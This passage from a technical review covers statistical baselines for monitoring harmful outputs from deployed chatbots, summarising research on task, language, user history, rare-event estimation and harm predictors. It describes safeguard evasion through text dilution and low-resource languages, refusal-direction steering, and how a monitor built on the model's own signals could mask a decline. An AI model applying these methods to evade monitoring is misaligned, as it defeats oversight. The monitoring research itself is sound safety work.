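| Style writing | 9.5% | 41.4% | 2.1% |

Every row used the same harmful texts, so the differences between rows came from the task. The task's effect depended heavily on the model. Qwen3 was 46 times as likely to give a harmful answer for translation as for style writing, but Gemini 3 Pro was only 1.5 times as likely.

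The grading exaggerates the effect for translation. OpenAI's moderation tool both selected the harmful texts and graded the answers, so it would usually flag a faithful translation of a text it had already flagged. Whether such a translation breaks a rule depends on the developer's policy, and a developer that allows people to translate hateful material would see a smaller effect.

The subject of the text also mattered. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers on an average of 7.3 of the nine tasks for violent text and 1.4 for hateful text. This is a reason to use a separate risk model for each rule, if there are enough harmful outputs to fit each one.

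Chu and colleagues also found that mixing harmful text with longer harmless text lowered the detection rates of four external safeguards by at least 25 percentage points. A developer who scores prompts can reduce this problem by scoring each section of a long document separately and using the highest score.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that the potential for harm varied by topic in ordinary use. The study used AI models to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. That potential was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5% of those on health, and under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

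If one percentage point of all traffic moved from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by at least about 0.07 percentage points, or 70 extra conversations per 100,000, even if the model did not change.

However, the ratings cover the user's behaviour as well as the AI's. A user who regularly asks the AI what to do raises the rating even if the answers are careful. Part of the difference between topics therefore comes from how users behave, so the figures can't be used directly as probabilities of a harmful output.

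In the same study, the share of user-submitted feedback conversations with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The timing matched the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the kinds of people sending feedback may also have changed, and Sharma and colleagues could not tell which was responsible. An expected count adjusted for topic would have shown how much of the rise came from a change in what people were discussing.

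Task and topic can be used in a baseline if a fixed classifier assigns them from the request alone. Such classifiers make mistakes. The one Yan and colleagues used to sort messages into 24 topics agreed with people on 82% of a small English sample. Errors of that size shrink the measured difference between safe and risky topics, so the expected count changes too little when the mix of requests does.

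### Language

Safety training can fail in languages that are rare on the web. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into such languages. The share of prompts that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%.

Later tests found smaller gaps between languages. Government-backed testers from eight countries and the European Union gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to about 700 prompts in each of ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15% of those in English. Answers in English were usually safer, except on privacy, where they did worse than answers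 in several other languages.

The automated grader in that test disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers and on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. It often passed answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details. Part of any measured language effect may therefore come from the grader. A baseline can still work despite this, because the same grader produces the observed count and the language coefficient accounts for its usual errors. But if a new model version began adding more warnings, the grader might miss more harm than before.

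*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) gave ten models the same 500 prompts, a quarter of them harmless, in each of twelve South Asian languages. An AI grader labeled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. A model's answers to a given prompt got the same label in all twelve languages only 12.8% of the time.

That figure makes the labels look less consistent than they are, because one differing label is enough to break the agreement. If each translation independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all twelve would match only 12% of the time. The model mattered more than the language. The unsafe share ranged from 1% for Grok-3 to 50% for Qwen 1.5, whereas the standard deviation of a model's safe share across languages was between 4 and 14 percentage points.

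A request can involve more than one language, such as a question in Hindi about an English web page. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) varied these languages separately. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a page that would help with the task. Each model could fetch the page or decline. The table shows the results when only the language of the request changed.

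| Outcome | English | Chinese and Hindi | Four languages rarer on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models: fetched the page | 46.9% | 55.9% | 73.2% |
| Four closed-weight models: harmful answer after fetching | 46.5% | 67.2% | 60.7% |
| Four small open-weight models: harmful answer after fetching | 64.3% | 58.4% | 52.7% |

The small models look safer in other languages mainly because they often failed to understand the request. They could state the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10% to 48% of requests in the four rarer languages. A later version with better Swahili might therefore produce more harmful answers in Swahili. The chart would correctly show more harm, but the cause would be greater ability, not weaker safety training.

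Requiring an answer in the page's language increased harm from 50.3% to 57.4% in the closed-weight models, while translating only the page did not consistently increase it. A baseline should therefore record the language of the request and any answer language the request specifies. It should leave out whether the model fetched a page, since that is the model's action.

All of these experiments used deliberately harmful prompts or a mix weighted towards them. No published study appears to give harm rates by language for ordinary traffic, and raw rates from traffic would not separate how the model behaves in a language from what speakers of that language ask.

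Suppose 5% of English requests and 10% of Korean requests to the two-type chatbot are sensitive, and the model treats both languages alike. The harm rates are then 14.75 per 100,000 requests in English and 24.5 in Korean. A baseline that used only language would assign Korean requests 1.66 times the risk of English ones. If the sensitive share of Korean requests later fell to 5%, the expected rate for Korean would still be 24.5 per 100,000. The model could then become 66% more harmful in Korean without its harm rate exceeding the baseline.

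A good prompt score solves this by accounting for the sensitive requests, so the Korean coefficient falls to zero. But if the score works as badly in Korean as PolyGuard did in Arabic, the language coefficient will again reflect what people ask rather than the language they use. Language is worth including only alongside a prompt score that works in that language.

### Users and their past conversations

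A few users may account for much of the harm, but there appear to be no published figures on how harmful chatbot requests are spread across accounts. The closest data, which are only loosely analogous, come from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that ten accounts there had written 20.5% of the toxic, manipulative or malicious items.

When harmful outputs are concentrated in a few users, a chart is less reliable even if the expected count is right. Suppose the chatbot's 14.75 harmful outputs a month come in bursts of five, each from one user. There are then 2.95 bursts a month on average, and each adds 5² = 25 to the variance, for a total of 73.75. The standard deviation is 8.6 instead of 3.8, so a chart designed for independent requests would give far more false alarms. A developer could instead count the accounts that receive at least one harmful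 output each week, and fit a risk model to that outcome.

The earlier conversation may also help predict the next answer. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected over 30,000 conversations with companion chatbots from screenshots that people posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They scored each message from 0 to 1 with OpenAI's moderation tool and compared each reply with the user's preceding turn. When the user's score was 0.5 higher, the chatbot's score was on average about 0.10 higher for sexual content and about 0.06 higher for harassment.

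The figures don't describe normal use, because people tend to share striking exchanges and 27% of these conversations contained extremely harmful content. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of earlier conversation. The user's preceding turn is the message the chatbot is answering, so a score for that message would already capture much of the effect.

It is also unclear whether users were influencing chatbots or chatbots were influencing users. The paper concludes that users mostly start the harmful exchanges, and on the first turn 662 users and 623 chatbots crossed the threshold for violent content. But over the first four turns, the paper's counts add up to 1,909 first crossings by chatbots and 1,476 by users. The paper acknowledges that users may also adapt to chatbots.

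### How history can hide a decline

Adjusting for earlier turns can hide a decline that began in those turns. In an invented example, 100,000 conversations have two answers each, and the first answer is sometimes provocative but within the rules. The second answer has a 0.002 probability of being harmful if the first was provocative, and a 0.00005 probability otherwise.

The reference model gives 2,000 provocative first answers, and a new version gives 6,000. The table compares three baselines for the second answers. To calculate the baseline that uses only the user's messages, we assume that half of the users who get a provocative answer reply angrily and that nobody else does.

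| | Reference model | New version | O−E for new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful second answers (O) | 8.9 | 16.7 | |
| E using the whole conversation | 8.9 | 16.7 | 0 |
| E using only the user's messages | 8.9 | 12.8 | +3.9 |
| E using no history | 8.9 | 8.9 | +7.8 |

Harmful second answers have risen by 88%, but the baseline computed from the whole conversation predicts all of them. Half of the increase is above the baseline computed from only the user's messages.

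Leaving out history can also cause errors. If outside events, rather than the model, had made the conversations more heated, someone using the baseline without history would still attribute all 7.8 extra harmful outputs to the model. The data from the second turn look the same in either case.

A safer feature is the account's record from before the monitoring period, such as whether the account received a harmful output in the three months before the new version's release. The new version can't have influenced that record. New accounts have no record, so they need their own category, and records become less informative as they age. The developer also has to keep a history of each user's behaviour, which raises privacy concerns.

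Another option is to treat the whole conversation as one case. The risk model then uses only the opening request to predict whether any answer in the conversation will be harmful. Harm that builds up over many turns still counts in O, and the model's answers cannot affect E. But the opening request is often a poor predictor of where a long conversation will go.

A developer can also calculate the expected count with and without conversation history. If the count with history starts to rise faster than the count without it, conversations are becoming riskier after they begin. Staff can then read a sample to find out whether users or the model are causing this. The count without history should remain the official baseline, because its errors cause unnecessary investigations rather than missed declines.

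### A small risk model with invented coefficients

The following logistic model combines a prompt score, a task, a language and an account record. Its coefficients are invented. A developer would fit real ones to graded answers from the reference model, correcting for rare events and sampling.

| Feature | Added to the log-odds | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −11.5 | |
| Prompt score, from 0 to 1 | 5.0 × score | × 1.65 for each 0.1 |
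| Task reworks a text that the user supplies | +1.0 | × 2.7 |
| Answer must be in a language other than English | +0.3 | × 1.35 |
| Account received a harmful output in the 90 days before monitoring | +1.5 | × 4.5 |

Take a user with such a record who asks, in English, for an insulting message to send to a neighbour. The prompt score is 0.90, so the log-odds are

−11.5 + 5.0 × 0.90 + 1.5 = −5.5.

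That is a probability of 0.00407, or 407 per 100,000. The same request from an account without a record would have a probability of 91 per 100,000. Here are the results for three requests:

| Request | Prompt score | Other features that apply | Log-odds | Harmful outputs per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe question in English | 0.02 | none | −11.4 | 1.1 |
| Translation of a news report about a riot into Hindi | 0.40 | task, language | −8.2 | 27 |
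| Insulting message to a neighbour | 0.90 | account record | −5.5 | 407 |

For 100,000 requests like the first, 1,000 like the second and 100 like the third, the expected count is 1.12 + 0.27 + 0.41 = 1.80. The recipe questions contribute most of this total, so an error in the constant would affect the total more than an error in the coefficient for account records.

The prompt score also needs a separate constant in the formula for each language. The toxicity classifier gave typical scores of 0.03 to harmless French messages and 0.83 to harmless Portuguese ones. That difference of 0.80 would add 4.0 to the log-odds and multiply the predicted odds by 55. The messages in that test resembled hate, so the gap would probably be smaller for everyday requests. Lowering the constant for Portuguese by the right amount would cancel the effect of the gap.

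The language term is also flawed, because it raises the odds by 35% for recipes and insults alike. When Nawal and colleagues tested closed-weight models with harmless requests, the models fetched the page about 95% of the time in both English and Igbo. With harmful requests, they fetched it 39.1% of the time in English and 73.3% in Igbo. Language may therefore matter mainly for risky requests. Replacing the flat 0.3 with 0.33 × score would keep the 35% increase for a request that scores 0.90 and cut it to less than 1% for a recipe.

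## 2024 to 2026: Estimating the harm probability of a single prompt

A surgeon operates on a patient once, so the patient's probability of death has to be estimated from the results of similar patients. But an AI model can answer the same prompt thousands of times, so the share of harmful answers directly estimates that prompt's harm probability. A developer can use these estimates to train or check a risk model.

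Plain repeated sampling works well for risky prompts, but when the probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 100,000, it takes 10 million answers to get a standard error of about 10% of that probability.

A smaller sample will often contain no harmful answers, but that doesn't mean the probability is zero. The chance that n answers are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

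p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 safe answers, the probability of harm could still be as high as 0.003, above the 0.002 for the two-type chatbot's sensitive requests. Lowering this upper limit to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 safe answers.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues put 313 harmful queries to five open-weight models, without trying to bypass the safeguards. The table shows the share of queries that led to at least one harmful answer. To produce the single answer, the model always chose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word).

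| Model | Single answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Mistakes by the AI grader could explain some of the increase. A grader that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of perfectly safe queries. Olmo's 17.9% suggests the grader made mistakes less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

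*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap by adding up the probabilities of the most likely continuations. Four models refused all 100 harmful requests when they always chose the most probable token, so a test with one such answer per prompt would have given them the same score. But harmful continuations had a total probability of 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.211 for a Mistral model.

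### Drawing harmful answers on purpose

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed. The developer draws answers from an altered model that often gives harmful ones. To correct for the alteration, the developer weights each answer by its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the altered model.

In this invented example, a prompt has only three possible answers:

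| Answer | Reference model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.5 | not needed |
| Short harmful answer | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Detailed harmful answer | 0.00008 | 0.3 | 0.000267 |

On average, 1,000 answers from the altered model include 200 short harmful answers and 300 detailed ones. The estimate is

(200 × 0.0001 + 300 × 0.000267) / 1,000 = (0.02 + 0.08) / 1,000 = 0.0001,

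which is the reference model's true harm probability. The standard error is about 4% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 7.5 million answers to match it, and 1,000 plain answers would usually contain no harm at all.

A real model can give a vast number of answers, each with its own weight. Language models assign a probability to every token they write, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. To find an answer's weight, the developer runs the answer through both models and divides one model's probability by the other's.

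The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the altered model rarely gives some of the harmful answers. Suppose it gives the short answer half the time and the detailed one only once in 10,000 answers. The weights become 0.00004 and 0.8. About 90% of runs of 1,000 answers will contain no detailed answer and give an estimate of 2 per 100,000. Most of the others will contain one and give an estimate of 82 per 100,000. The average over many runs is still the correct 10 per 100,000, but a single run usually gives a fifth of that. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, warn that the weights in such a run can look steady, so checking them won't reveal the missing answers.

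Angell and colleagues make the altered model by steering the original. They average its internal activations over 128 harmful prompts and over 128 harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction linked to refusal, and partly removing it from the activations makes the model refuse less.

Too much steering produces answers that the original model would almost never write, which makes the weights vary wildly. Small differences also compound over a long answer. A ratio of 1.01 per token multiplies to about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. One remedy is to use the altered model for only the opening tokens and the original model for the rest, because those later tokens have a ratio of exactly 1. Another is to blend the two models' token probabilities. The team searched for good settings on 10% of the queries and then used one altered model for all of them.

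Its estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain answers but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The team reports that 500 answers are enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. That claim is hard to check because, at this probability, 10,000 plain answers contain about one harmful answer. Even at 1 in 1,000 they contain about ten, so the 95% range runs from roughly half the estimate to nearly twice it.

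### Tests at lower probabilities

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) tested the steering method on a rarer event, in which a very small model continues a children's story with toxic text. A reference run of about a million answers gave a probability of 1.24 per 100,000. The steering method's average estimate was 1.67 per 100,000, using 14,336 answers per run.

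The two figures are compatible, since the reference run contained only about 13 toxic stories. The spread between runs is more worrying, with a standard deviation of 3.72 per 100,000 for steering, compared with about 2.94 expected from plain sampling with the same number of answers. Steering produced far fewer estimates of zero, about 11% against an expected 84% for plain sampling, but a few very high estimates made its overall spread larger.

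Liu and colleagues may not have used the steering method at its best. In their test of Llama 3.1 8B on disinformation, the steered model gave harmful answers less often (2.34%) than the original model (2.59%).

Their own method samples only from the original model. It writes many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by their internal activations. It then copies answers from sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. On the toxic story, the best version had a standard deviation of 2.00, which makes it about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

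This method is also more accurate when a developer changes the rules. In another story test, the team widened the definition of toxic after sampling and reused the old answers. The steering method's estimate was 58% too low because the team had steered its model toward the narrower definition. Estimates from most versions of the new method were within about 2%.

Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, where plain sampling would need about 100 billion answers for a 10% standard error. They retrained the model to make the event more common, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included.

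Most of those events were the appearance of a particular token, whose true probability the team could calculate with little compute. The training also requires a smooth score that rises as the model gets closer to the event. Such a score is easy to write for a token but much harder for harassment or bad medical advice. Even with a good score and 128 answers per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16.

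### A bound that cannot be too high

A developer who suspects that a risk model underestimates a prompt's risk needs only a lower bound on that risk. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute one in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* by searching the tree of possible answers, in which each branch adds a token.

At each step, their program extends the unfinished answer with the highest score. The score combines the answer's probability with how closely the model's activations resemble those for harmful answers. If the grader marks the extended text as harmful, the program adds its probability to a running total and stops extending that branch. Otherwise it adds the most probable next tokens as new branches. The total is a lower bound on the true probability, because the program counts each harmful branch only once. If the activations predict harm poorly, the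 bound will be low but still valid.

The proof assumes that once the grader labels an answer harmful, the label stays the same however the answer continues. In three of the experiments the grader was a list of forbidden terms, which automatically meets that condition. A grader that assesses the whole answer might change the label if later text rejects what was just described.

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the bound for one prompt to a small Llama model was 4 in 10 million. Plain sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave an upper limit of 5.2%, so the true probability could lie anywhere in a range spanning a factor of more than 100,000. (Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided 95% interval, which changes the upper limit from 3/n to about 3.7/n.)

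A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses tokens. When the team lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2, the bound for the same prompt fell to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. Developers should therefore estimate harm probabilities at the temperature their service uses.

### Averages and extremes over many prompts

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) had estimated a different probability, that of a random input making a model produce a particular token. Their models always chose the most probable token, so all the randomness came from the input. This probability is closer to an expected harm rate, which also averages over inputs.

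The experiments used models with one, two or four layers and eight artificial kinds of input, such as random strings of Python code. The true probabilities, measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs, ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. Each method could make only 65,536 model calls.

Two methods used importance sampling, changing the inputs to favour tokens that made the target token more likely. A third split each set of internal activations into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which turned 65,536 real examples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The fourth fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by recombination. Fitting a bell curve barely beat guessing a constant.

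Wu and Hilton produced these rankings after applying a correction fitted using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while recombination tended to overestimate. Which method was best depended on how heavily each error was weighted, and both errors matter for a baseline.

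Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small sample of queries to forecast the highest harm probability in a much larger set. They estimated the harm probability of each query in the sample, fit a line to the ten highest after a logarithmic transformation, and extended the line to the larger set.

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁵. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent shrinks by a sixth, from 6 to 5. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same fraction with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 4.17 at 10,000 queries and 3.47 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then have a probability of about 10^(−3.47), or 34 in 100,000.

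The team tested this on queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a model can calculate without generating answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the maximum across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

The maximum harm probability across queries can't replace the average. In the two-type chatbot, the maximum is 0.002, about 14 times the average of 0.0001475. The maximum also tends to rise as more queries arrive, even if the average stays the same.

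Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output among many queries. When that chance is low, it is close to the expected number of harmful outputs, so this forecast is closer to what a baseline requires. But forecasts made from 1,000 queries were typically off by a factor of about 20, too large an error to detect a doubling in harm. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the sample, whereas a baseline has to work when the mix of requests changes.

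### From single prompts to a baseline

| Estimate | Cost in the tests | Use for a risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 10,000 answers per prompt | Training target, or an upper limit if no answer is harmful |
| Importance sampling by steering | 500 to 1,000 answers per prompt, plus building the altered model | Training target |
| Tree search | 1,000 tokens per setting, and about an hour on one H100 chip for a prompt at several settings | Lower bound that can expose an underprediction |
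| Extrapolated maximum | 100 to 500 answers per query when sampled | Warning of a very risky prompt |

The lower bound can show that a risk model's prediction is too low, and the upper bound can show that it is too high. If the model predicts a harm probability of 1 in 100 million for a prompt whose lower bound is 4 in 10 million, the prediction is too low by a factor of at least 40. If it predicts 0.002 and the reference model gives 3,000 safe answers in a row, the prediction is probably too high by a factor of at least 2.

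A developer can train on the estimates by using them in place of yes-or-no labels in an ordinary logistic regression. A prompt with an estimate of 0.0001 then counts as 0.0001 of a harmful output and 0.9999 of a safe one. The developer should not fit to the logarithms of the estimates. In the example with the missing detailed answer, the estimates of 2 and 82 per 100,000 average out to the correct 10, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 2.9.

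With a fixed budget, sampling many prompts is usually more informative than sampling many answers to a few. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword 309 of their queries 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. One query's estimated probability of harm for Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 0.28 with the riskiest of the 25 wordings, though the lower figure is very uncertain. Plain sampling showed the same pattern. With 100 answers per query, 11% of a subset of queries led to harm in their original wording and 61% in their riskiest. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk of similar requests.

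Sampling 500 answers to every live request would take far too much compute. Liu and colleagues cite more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, which would require more than 1.25 trillion answers. Those answers would also have to come from the reference model, not the monitored one. A developer can instead sample answers to a few thousand prompts once and use the results to train a predictor that scores each new request with little compute. If only the average harm rate matters, replaying a sample of traffic with one answer per request is simpler.

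Angell and colleagues did not test their method on ordinary requests, which remain the main gap. Steering a model away from refusal may not reveal the rare ways a recipe question can lead to a harmful output. Ordinary requests account for about a third of the two-type chatbot's expected harmful outputs, so a developer would still need to grade a large sample of traffic to estimate their risk.

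## 2025 and 2026: Predicting whether a model will answer harmfully

A baseline needs a predictor that uses little enough compute to score every request. Several research teams have trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer will be harmful, some from the request alone and others from the first signs of the answer. Most of these teams want to block harmful answers, so they usually test the classifiers' ranking rather than their calibration.

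### What the prompt alone can predict

Mishra and colleagues compared seven open-weight models (three Gemma, two Llama and two Qwen) and found that the labels that came with the prompts poorly predicted which answers would be harmful. The models gave 1,535 harmful answers, or 3.66% of the total.

Whether a prompt led to a harmful answer often depended on which model answered. Of the 509 prompts that led to at least one harmful answer, 159 did so with exactly one model and only 18 with all seven. Another 43 led all three Gemma models to answer harmfully but none of the other four.

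Chance explains part of this, because each model answered each prompt only once. If every model had a 50% chance of answering some prompt harmfully, all seven would do so less than 1% of the time. But chance can't explain why, on the same 6,000 prompts, Gemma 3 27B gave about 370 harmful answers and Qwen 2.5 14B only about 90. If a developer fitted a risk model to Gemma's answers and used it to monitor Qwen, the number of harmful answers from Qwen could quadruple before it exceeded the baseline. The risk model therefore has to be fitted to answers from one reference model.

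The team then tuned five classifiers on the grader's labels, using each prompt with its full answer, and tested them with and without the answer. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, and the area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Guessing would score 0.036.

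| Classifier | Prompt only, before tuning | Prompt only, after tuning | Prompt and answer, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA | 0.060 | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.302 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.071 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| WildGuard | 0.041 | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.037 | 0.052 | 0.885 |

Four of the five tuned classifiers scored 0.38 to 0.51 from the prompt alone, more than ten times the score from guessing, so the prompt helps predict whether the answer will be harmful. Llama Guard 3 is the exception, probably because its makers designed it to judge answers. The team did not train any of the five on prompts alone, so classifiers trained that way may well score higher.

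The test also lowered the prompt-only scores by pooling the answers of seven models, because a classifier that sees only the prompt has to give all seven answers the same score. The 509 prompts that led to harm received about 3,560 answers, and only 43% were harmful. Even a perfect prompt-only classifier would therefore have to flag more safe answers than harmful ones to catch all the harm. A classifier trained for a single model would not have this problem.

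None of these figures measure calibration, and the tuning distorted some of the probabilities. For Prompt-Guard-2 and WildGuard, the team repeated harmful examples until they made up 20% of the training data, up from 3.7%. That multiplies the odds of harm in the training data by about 6.5, so a developer would have to divide the predicted odds by 6.5 before adding up the probabilities.

### Two predictors that use the start of the answer

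*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) predicts harm from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. It records these numbers just after the model writes the first token of its answer. For each layer, a simple classifier finds the numbers that best separate harmful answers from safe ones. The method keeps these, groups those that rise and fall together, and averages each group. In one test, this reduced 92,160 numbers to 648. A small neural network then turns the averages into a probability of harm.

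To get the training labels, the team had the model finish each answer and used three AI graders to judge whether the answer was harmful. The team kept only the answers on which all three graders agreed. This removed about a quarter of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and an eighth of those from Qwen3 8B, so the main results leave out the borderline cases.

ForeSight had the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, in nine of ten tests. Its scores ranged from 64 to 83 out of 100. The 83 is weak evidence because the reported figures are consistent with a test set of 94 answers with a single harmful one, which ForeSight caught while wrongly flagging one safe answer. When the team trained ForeSight on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, its average F1 was between 42 and 72. The paper reports no calibration measures.

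*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's output probabilities for the next token. At each of the first few steps, it computes a weighted average of the numerical representations of the 50 most probable tokens. A second language model combines these averages with the prompt to predict the probability that the finished answer will be harmful.

The training target is also a probability. For each unfinished answer, the team had the model write 16 endings and used the share that a grader labelled harmful. If 4 of the 16 endings are harmful, the target is 0.25. A target from repeated sampling suits a baseline better than a yes-or-no label from one ending.

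The team compared ProbGuard with 13 other methods on three models and three sets of prompts. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and target. ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations of model and prompt set. On one set of prompts to Qwen3 8B, it scored 0.014 after ten tokens, and the best alternative scored 0.115. The team also claims the best calibration in all nine combinations, but in one of them another method, ShieldHead, had a slightly lower expected calibration error, 0.094 against 0.099.

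The comparison favours ProbGuard because it was trained to predict the same kind of target used in the test, whereas most of the guard models were trained to give yes-or-no verdicts. The targets are also rough, since estimates from 16 endings typically differed from those from 128 endings by 0.07, which could account for about a third of the 0.014.

### Why the monitored model's own signals can't set the baseline

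Both methods break the rule that a baseline must not use anything the monitored model produces. ForeSight needs the first token of the answer, and the ProbGuard tests used at least five. A developer could instead use the hidden states from just before the first token, although ForeSight was less accurate with those. That would still break the rule, because the hidden states come from the monitored model and can change when it does.

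Wang and colleagues shifted a model's hidden states in the direction that ForeSight associates with harm. The average predicted probability of harm rose from 0.43 to 0.65, while the share of harmful answers rose only from 79.3% to 81.5%. A baseline built on those predictions would have risen by half, and the slightly worse model would have looked better than before relative to that baseline. The harm rates are imprecise, since even a random shift changed the rate by about five percentage points, but the rise in predicted probability is large.

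ProbGuard has the same weakness. A version trained only on Qwen3 8B also predicted accurately for a Llama model and a Gemma model. This means one predictor can safeguard several models, but it also means that if an update changed the monitored model's behaviour, the baseline's expected count would change too.

Suppose the two-type chatbot becomes twice as harmful, so that 100,000 requests a month yield 29.5 harmful outputs instead of 14.75. If the predictor predicts 80% of the increase, E rises to 26.55 and O−E is only 2.95, or 0.6 standard deviations above zero. With a fixed baseline, O−E would be 14.75, or 3.8 standard deviations. With the predictor, the developer would need about 45 months of traffic to get as clear a signal as the fixed baseline gives in one month.

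Retraining can also cause prediction errors that are harder to foresee, because it can rearrange a model's hidden states. A predictor fitted to the old version may then give numbers that are too high or too low for the new one. Huang and colleagues report that a hidden-state predictor trained on Qwen3 8B did not work at all on the other two models.

ProbGuard is still useful for blocking harmful answers. When it monitored the first ten steps, none of six kinds of jailbreak attack on Qwen3 8B succeeded more than 1% of the time.

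### Running the predictor on a frozen reference model

A defender of these methods can reply that the developer should run the predictor on a frozen copy of the reference model. Each request then goes to both the monitored model, which writes the answer the user sees, and the frozen copy, which supplies only the hidden states or output probabilities the predictor needs. The frozen copy doesn't change if the monitored model deteriorates, so E doesn't rise.

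This reply is sound. The predictor can even use the opening of the frozen copy's answer, because that is not the answer under review. Long conversations are still a problem, because the monitored model wrote the earlier turns that both models receive.

The main objection is the cost of keeping an old model running, with its old system instructions, and having it process every request. ForeSight would need the old model to write only one token, but processing a long document or conversation is still expensive. The developer can save money by running the old model on a random sample of requests and counting harmful outputs only in that sample.

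A developer running the frozen copy could also let it finish each answer, grade the results and compare the two counts. This requires no risk model, and any errors the grader makes equally often on both models cancel on average. But both counts vary by chance. For the chatbot, the standard deviation of the difference is √29.5, or 5.4, instead of 3.8, so the same precision takes twice as many requests. A predictor avoids this extra noise but adds a calibration error, which does not shrink as more requests arrive.

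Neither paper tests its predictor as a baseline. Both teams mainly used prompts chosen for being harmful, so a developer would have to refit either predictor on ordinary requests.

### What guard-model scores mean

A guard model's score for the request takes far fewer resources to obtain than a frozen model's hidden states, and it does not depend on the monitored model. But developers can't treat these scores as probabilities of harm. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found that the models tend to be overconfident.

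Some guard models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, which can make them extremely overconfident. Na (2026) found in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* that 99.8% of the scores from one such model, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, were at zero or one. When Na set the threshold to wrongly flag only 1% of safe cases, the model kept about a tenth of its recall. Na's own guard model, which gives a score without writing out its reasoning, had an expected calibration error of 4.3%.

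Suppose a guard model gave each of the chatbot's sensitive requests a score of one and every other request a zero. Adding up its scores would give an expected count of 5,000 a month instead of 14.75. The developer could still use the scores to sort requests into two groups and estimate a harm rate for each, as the two-type risk model does. But scores of only one or zero can't separate the riskier requests in a group from the safer ones.

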